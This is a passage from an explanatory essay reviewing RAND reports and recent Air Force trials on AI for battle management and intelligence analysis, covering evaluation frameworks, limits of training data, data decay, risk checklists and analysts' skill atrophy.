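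Volume 1 describes the combined system as robust against sensor noise. This is true of the noise in the experiment, which the adviser's table described correctly. The experiment didn't test conditions that would make the table wrong, such as an enemy jamming the sensor in a new way. The study defines robustness in terms of unanticipated conditions, so the result is weaker than Volume 1's description suggests. The targets also followed fixed circular paths over a map without obstacles, which is far easier than the radar officer's job.

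### Rescuing a missing crew

Rescues of isolated personnel are rare and differ from one another, so there is little data for training software. The third case therefore drew on a human expert's knowledge. In its scenario, a US ("Blue") reconnaissance aircraft goes down over an unfriendly country ("Red"), and Blue wants to recover the crew and secure or destroy the aircraft's secret equipment.

The tool works in four steps:

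1. Planners list the actions open to each side in two rounds. Blue can send drones or mobilise recovery teams, for instance, and Red can declare a no-fly zone.
2. An expert states how strongly each event promotes or prevents another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blue's control of the air, for example, makes it very unlikely (−0.9) that Red can keep fighters near the site.
3. The program uses these numbers to calculate the chance of each outcome for every pair of strategies. After limits on resources, Red had 27 strategies and Blue had 30, which makes 810 pairs.
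4. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can do better by changing its own.

The planners also decide what each outcome is worth. Here the crew counted for four times as much as the equipment:

*utility = 0.8 × crew secured + 0.2 × equipment secured*

The equilibrium was a mix of two strategies. With a probability of 67 per cent, Blue should send drones and establish regular contact with the crew, then secure or destroy the equipment. With a probability of 33 per cent, it should mobilise recovery teams and then neutralise threats to the crew. The more likely strategy doesn't mobilise the recovery teams, even though the crew matters most. An experienced planner would want to know why, and would probably check the expert's numbers first. The authors describe the example as notional and used a simplified formula to build the tables of causal strengths,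 so it demonstrates the calculation and isn't advice on rescues. They also note that it treats the enemy as perfectly rational.

The human-and-machine combination scored 192 for suitability, against 138 for people alone. Both scores are ratings from the framework. Only a trial with working planners could show whether the tool helps, and nobody ran one. The authors attribute the difference partly to robustness, but both options have the same robustness rating. A higher rating for assuredness, which their explanation omits, accounts for 30 of the 54 extra points.

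### The recommendations and the trials since

The authors favoured hybrids in all three cases. Volume 1 recommends that the Air Force reuse and combine existing algorithms, build test environments that resemble C2 more closely than games do, invest in robustness and assuredness, and use the method to decide which systems to develop.

Several of the eight recommendations are about measurement. The authors wanted the Air Force to assess how well an algorithm performs, whether it helps the mission, and whether units can keep it running. For an air attack planner, that would mean recording how long it takes to produce a plan, the share of targets destroyed, and the availability of people who can fix errors. They also suggested starting with C2 processes that have fewer difficulties, or giving software only the subtasks that suit it.

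In 2025 the Air Force began a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, in April, military operators and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building prototypes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In the second, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. One adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the enthusiastic press release with an official's more measured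 account.

The third trial, in autumn 2025, compared people with software. Teams from the US, Canada and the UK had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting ship, among other problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs).

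This is a clear advance on the 2021 cases, in which each program handled one narrow problem that researchers had specified beforehand. But the comparison favours the software, since it sets the best of several tools against people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people tended to forget or misremember under pressure.

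The trial measured speed and validity, which correspond roughly to computational efficiency and soundness in the 2021 study. It was a much weaker test of robustness. The company with the best tool had put all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a consistent form beforehand, the trial used unclassified approximations of real data, and people added the effects of weather by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan.

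One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That is close to the division of labour the 2021 study recommended, but somebody still has to find and fix the remaining fifth. The published times cover only the software's generation of plans, so a planning team that checks and corrects them will save less time than the drop from 19 minutes to one.

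## AI for intelligence analysts and the limits of its training data

The organisers of the battle-management trials gave everyone a briefing pack. In a real operation, intelligence analysts have to produce much of what goes into such a pack. RAND's two-volume report *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (January 2021) looked at whether AI could help them. Menthe was the lead author.

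The Air Force's intelligence staff asked how new tools could help the AF DCGS cope with growing demand. The researchers assessed the network's tools and working practices, surveyed available AI methods, and studied cases from past operations in which analysts had struggled.

### The duty to examine every collection

Menthe and colleagues found that the need to analyze everything collected limited analysts' ability to work on higher-level problems. If an aircraft films a road for twelve hours, somebody has to go through the film, even if nothing happens. Answering a larger question, such as whether a rival army has changed how it hides its missile launchers, might take weeks of comparing video, radar and intercepted signals from many flights. Analysts who spend every shift on that day's flights seldom get to such questions. The network's databases added to the problem because they didn't make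 it easy to find information somebody had already collected.

The larger questions had become more urgent since the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. Menthe had also contributed to *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence* (Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues, 2016), a report on lessons from past operations, which recommended exercises in analysis for operations other than irregular warfare.

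In the 2021 study, Menthe and colleagues proposed using software to relieve analysts of routine work so that they could do strategic analysis. But they held that AI alone would not be enough, and that the Air Force would also have to introduce it properly and have analysts with the right skills and training to work alongside it.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose, to use invented figures, that routine tasks take 70 per cent of an analyst's time and that software makes them ten times faster:

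*time needed = 30% + (70% ÷ 10) = 37%*

The analyst can now do about 2.7 times as much work, which is a big gain but much less than tenfold. Even infinitely fast software couldn't raise that above about 3.3 times, because the other 30 per cent of the work still takes as long as before. If the sensors then collect 2.7 times as much, and somebody must still exploit all of it, the analyst is as busy as ever and no closer to answering the question about launchers. The Air Force therefore has to decide what analysts may ignore, which is a decision for managers and commanders.

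Two months after RAND published the study, an Air Force official named Ledé made a much bolder claim, telling Breaking Defense that an AI system installed in the AF DCGS had raised analysts' output tenfold. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain across an analyst's whole job is possible only if at most a tenth of the work stays at its old speed. Such a gain is plausible for a narrow task such as counting aircraft on a runway, but hard to believe for intelligence analysis in general. It also matters what Ledé was counting, because analysts could produce ten times as many reports without commanders learning ten times as much, which is the difficulty Tingstad and colleagues had with measures of effort. Even if the figure is right, it came from one success. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force was still hoping at the time that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would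 help it turn demonstrations into permanent programmes.

A gain measured when an AI system is installed may also fade. In a separate RAND study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) argued that agencies must keep evaluating a system as part of regular maintenance, because the world around it keeps changing.

### How long a trained program stays good

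The Air Force later asked RAND to consider broadly what AI cannot do. RAND responded with a five-volume series, with case studies of cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning. It chose these areas to show different kinds of limits. Menthe was the first of ten authors on the summary volume, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Menthe, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and also co-wrote the volumes on cybersecurity and wargames.

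In the cybersecurity volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two common tasks, detecting intruders on a network and identifying malware (harmful software), and found that the datasets for both suffer from distributional shift. An intrusion detector is trained on examples of ordinary and hostile traffic from a past period. Then staff join and leave, the organisation buys new software, and attackers change their methods, partly because defenders have learned to catch the old ones. The detector makes more mistakes because it stays the same while the traffic changes.

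A common way of testing software can hide this. Developers often shuffle all their data and hold back a random part for the test. If the data runs from January to December, the program is trained and tested on examples from the same months. The test never includes a month that is new to the program, but the program will face new months as soon as anyone uses it.

Steier and colleagues therefore recommend "dataset segmentation tests" for any AI-based cybersecurity system. To measure change over time, a developer can divide the data by date, train the program on an early segment and test it on later ones. The fall in performance gives an estimate of the "data decay rate", and from that the developer can estimate the program's shelf life, meaning how long it will last before it needs complete retraining. Suppose a detector finds 96 per cent of attacks in the month after its training data ends,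 then loses 1.5 percentage points a month, and headquarters won't accept less than 90 per cent:

*shelf life = (96 − 90) ÷ 1.5 = 4 months*

These numbers are invented, and real performance may not decline at a steady rate. A detector might work well for a year and then fail within a week when a new type of attack appears. The shelf life is forecast from past change, so it is more useful for planning routine retraining than as a guarantee.

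The study also recommends standard statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single measurement. If the measurement is the size of files crossing a network, the test works out, for every size *x*, the share of files no larger than *x* in each sample. It then takes the biggest gap between the two shares:

*D = maximum over x of |F*<sub>January</sub>*(x) − F*<sub>June</sub>*(x)|*

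If 60 per cent of January's files are no larger than one megabyte, but only 35 per cent of June's are, the gap at that point is 0.25. With thousands of files in each sample, a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance.

Staff can run this test immediately because nobody has to sort the new traffic into attacks and harmless activity first, but it can't show whether the change matters. Moving to a new backup system may greatly change the pattern of file sizes without making any attack harder to spot, and an attacker who imitates normal traffic may leave the pattern unchanged. A segmentation test measures the errors themselves, but it needs labelled data, which takes time to prepare.

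The usual remedy for a weak machine-learning program is more data, but in cybersecurity the data also has to be recent. If a detector's examples go stale after four months and an organisation can label 1,000 attacks a month, it will never have more than about 4,000 fresh examples. Steier and colleagues conclude that the need for recent data limits how much is available for training, and therefore how well the AI can perform.

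They wrote mainly for headquarters and other large organisations with the bandwidth and computing power to update their systems regularly. A small unit with a poor connection would find it much harder to retrain a program every four months. Software that recognises vehicles faces a similar problem if an enemy changes its camouflage.

### Spare parts and wargames

Data can also be scarce because the question is too specific. In the predictive maintenance volume, which Menthe did not co-write, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) advised the Air Force to use AI in spare parts planning only to analyse failures, and not to choose which parts should go from which depot to which base. If the Air Force had records of 600 failures of a pump, that might be enough to learn roughly how long the pump lasts. Divided among three depots and 40 bases, those records would average five failures for each pairing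 of depot and base, which is too few to learn anything useful.

The shortage is more severe for wargames, since there is no data on a modern war between the United States and China. In a wargame, people play commanders and see where their decisions lead. AI's success at games had made many people hope that it could improve wargames or extend them to new problems. Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) assessed the limits of using AI in wargames and the investments that might make it productive.

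Two of their RAND colleagues, Worman and Rooney (2025), think AI can help where there are clear measures of effectiveness and people can check the results with other tools, as when working out whether a fleet has enough fuel to reach a port. But they warn of "a dangerous mirage of knowledge" if AI replaces human judgement, for example by impersonating an enemy leader. If a program played such a leader 10,000 times overnight, every game would depend on the same assumptions about how that leader thinks. The results would look like a large body of evidence, but the last 9,000 games would add very little to what anyone knows about the real person.

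Some of the limits described in the series may be temporary. In the volume on mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) recommended that the Air Force keep following research on reinforcement learning, because the field moves quickly, and make its existing simulators compatible with AI software. Better algorithms may learn more from fewer examples, but they can't provide data from a war that hasn't happened.

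### Data that software can combine

By December 2025 the AF DCGS had become the Air Force's "primary sense-making weapon system", according to the service's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025). The sense-making report Menthe co-wrote that year covers how analysts there and elsewhere can combine several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets.

Warren and colleagues begin by calling for the Air Force to build its datasets carefully and attach the right metadata, meaning labels such as when and where a sensor recorded something. These labels support "object-based production", in which analysts file everything they know about an object, such as a launcher, under that object instead of under the sensor or report it came from. If a sensor's clock is wrong by ten minutes, its time labels will be wrong too, and a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will appear ten kilometres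 from its true position. Software may then attach the lorry's record to a different vehicle.

Analysts also need to anticipate how an AI system will fail, which they can do, according to the report, if they understand the limits of the information it relies on. A machine-learning program relies on its training data, so if that data includes launchers only in deserts, the program may miss them in snow. An expert system relies on facts and rules that people have written down. A rule that launchers always travel with a fuel lorry will fail when a launcher travels without one.

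According to the report, expert systems are still important. They don't need thousands of examples, which is an advantage when a target is rare, and an analyst who doubts an answer can read the rule behind it. In the 2021 study of command decisions, the systems that don't learn also scored far better on assuredness. But an expert system can become outdated too if nobody updates its rules.

This advice is harder to follow with large language models. An analyst can find out that a vehicle detector's training images included no snow, but nobody can read all the text used to train a commercial chatbot to see what is missing. Analysts would instead have to learn its weaknesses by testing it on questions they can already answer.

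### Which tools to adopt first

The report distinguishes nondisruptive AI from disruptive AI, which would change the way people work. Warren and colleagues expect the Air Force to need disruptive AI later and recommend adopting nondisruptive AI early to prepare for it. They also advise the service to be selective and favour tools that fit into existing workflows and need less training, because analysts who have already had to learn many programs may have "tool fatigue" and little patience for another.

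This is in tension with the 2021 study, in which the existing workflow was part of the problem. A program that helps analysts write up every collection a little faster would fit in easily and tire nobody, but analysts would still have to examine everything. The Air Force could keep choosing convenient tools and never make the larger change. The report's shared road map might prevent this if it sets a point at which the service will reconsider the duty to examine everything.

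Warren and colleagues examine the risks of a notional AI system and recommend that every sense-making organisation assess the tools it proposes. One method they suggest is a STOPES analysis, which covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. According to Tradewind AI, STOPES adds the operational and sustainability headings to an older business checklist.

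The example below illustrates the method with a hypothetical program that combines radar and video to suggest which vehicles are missile launchers.

| Heading | A question about the launcher program |
|---|---|
| Social | Could it mistake civilian lorries for launchers and put their drivers in danger? |
| Technological | Does it still work if the enemy jams the radar? |
| Operational | What do analysts do if it stops working during an attack? |
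| Political | How would an ally react to a strike based on its error? |
| Economic | Who pays to label new data and retrain it? |
| Sustainability | How much energy does it use? |

A list like this can reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss, such as having no budget for retraining. Under Tradewind AI's guidance, the questions are meant to encourage thought about risk and are not criteria for approving or rejecting a system. An organisation could therefore record a serious danger to civilians and buy the system anyway. Someone with authority still has to decide which answers would rule a system out.

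### When analysts lose practice

Software that works well also carries a risk, because analysts who no longer search video for launchers may get worse at it and be unable to take over when the program fails. Warren and colleagues recommend a plan to limit this "skill atrophy". The plan could include datasets for training analysts to recognise useful data themselves.

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, adds that people often trust a generally reliable program even when they know it sometimes fails. It cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep users alert.

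Whether this is true in a given case depends on how much attention people lose. Suppose a poor program gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong and a wary analyst catches nine in ten of the errors. The analyst then misses errors in 2 per cent of all answers. A better program gets only 4 per cent wrong, but its trusting user catches just one error in five, so 3.2 per cent of answers contain errors the user misses. If that user caught half the errors, the figure would be 2 per cent, the same as with the poor program. These figures are invented, but they show why testing the program alone is not enough. The Air Force would also need to plant known errors and record how many its analysts catch, much as the researchers in the prison experiments staged their incidents.

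### Language models in intelligence work

The strongest case against so much caution comes from language models. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued in *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) that if agencies adapted the tools then available, they could already speed up several stages of analysis, including searching for new data, planning reports and checking their classification. It expected later systems to take over routine jobs such as translation by themselves. On this view, managers who restrict the tools also take a risk, because their analysts will be slower and cover less.

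Language models avoid part of the data shortage. They have already learned from an enormous amount of general text, so an agency can use one to translate a document without first collecting thousands of labelled military examples. The 2024 finding that AI is "data hungry" therefore matters less for work with text, but the shortage is still a serious obstacle to tracking launchers by radar, where there is no comparable public library to learn from.

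*Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on two military case studies and finds that AI could let staffs work faster with fewer people. The main obstacle was access to data, more than the software. The paper recommends that others adopt the practice of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together, and that commands learn from using the tools in real operations. This is good evidence that waiting for perfect tools would be a mistake, and it also supports Warren and colleagues' emphasis on data.

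The evidence is less encouraging for judgements about combat and the future. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) warns that combat data is scarce and that language models can be confidently wrong. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning*, published the same month, found AI promising for tracking indicators of conflict risk with more kinds of data, and for setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. But it judged that AI was not yet making compelling predictions. A list of possible outcomes is still useful to an analyst who has an hour to brief a commander on an unfamiliar country, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast.

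Intelligence agencies have since begun to build language models into their systems. GovCIO Media's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value* describes a planned Defense Intelligence Agency platform that would let analysts query language models and older datasets together. The platform would use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an organisation's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model to answer from.

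Retrieval eases the problem of stale training data, because staff can add new reports to the collection without retraining the model. An analyst can also check the answer against the retrieved passages. But the search can find only material that is stored and labelled well enough, and in 2021 storage and labelling in the AF DCGS's databases were poor.
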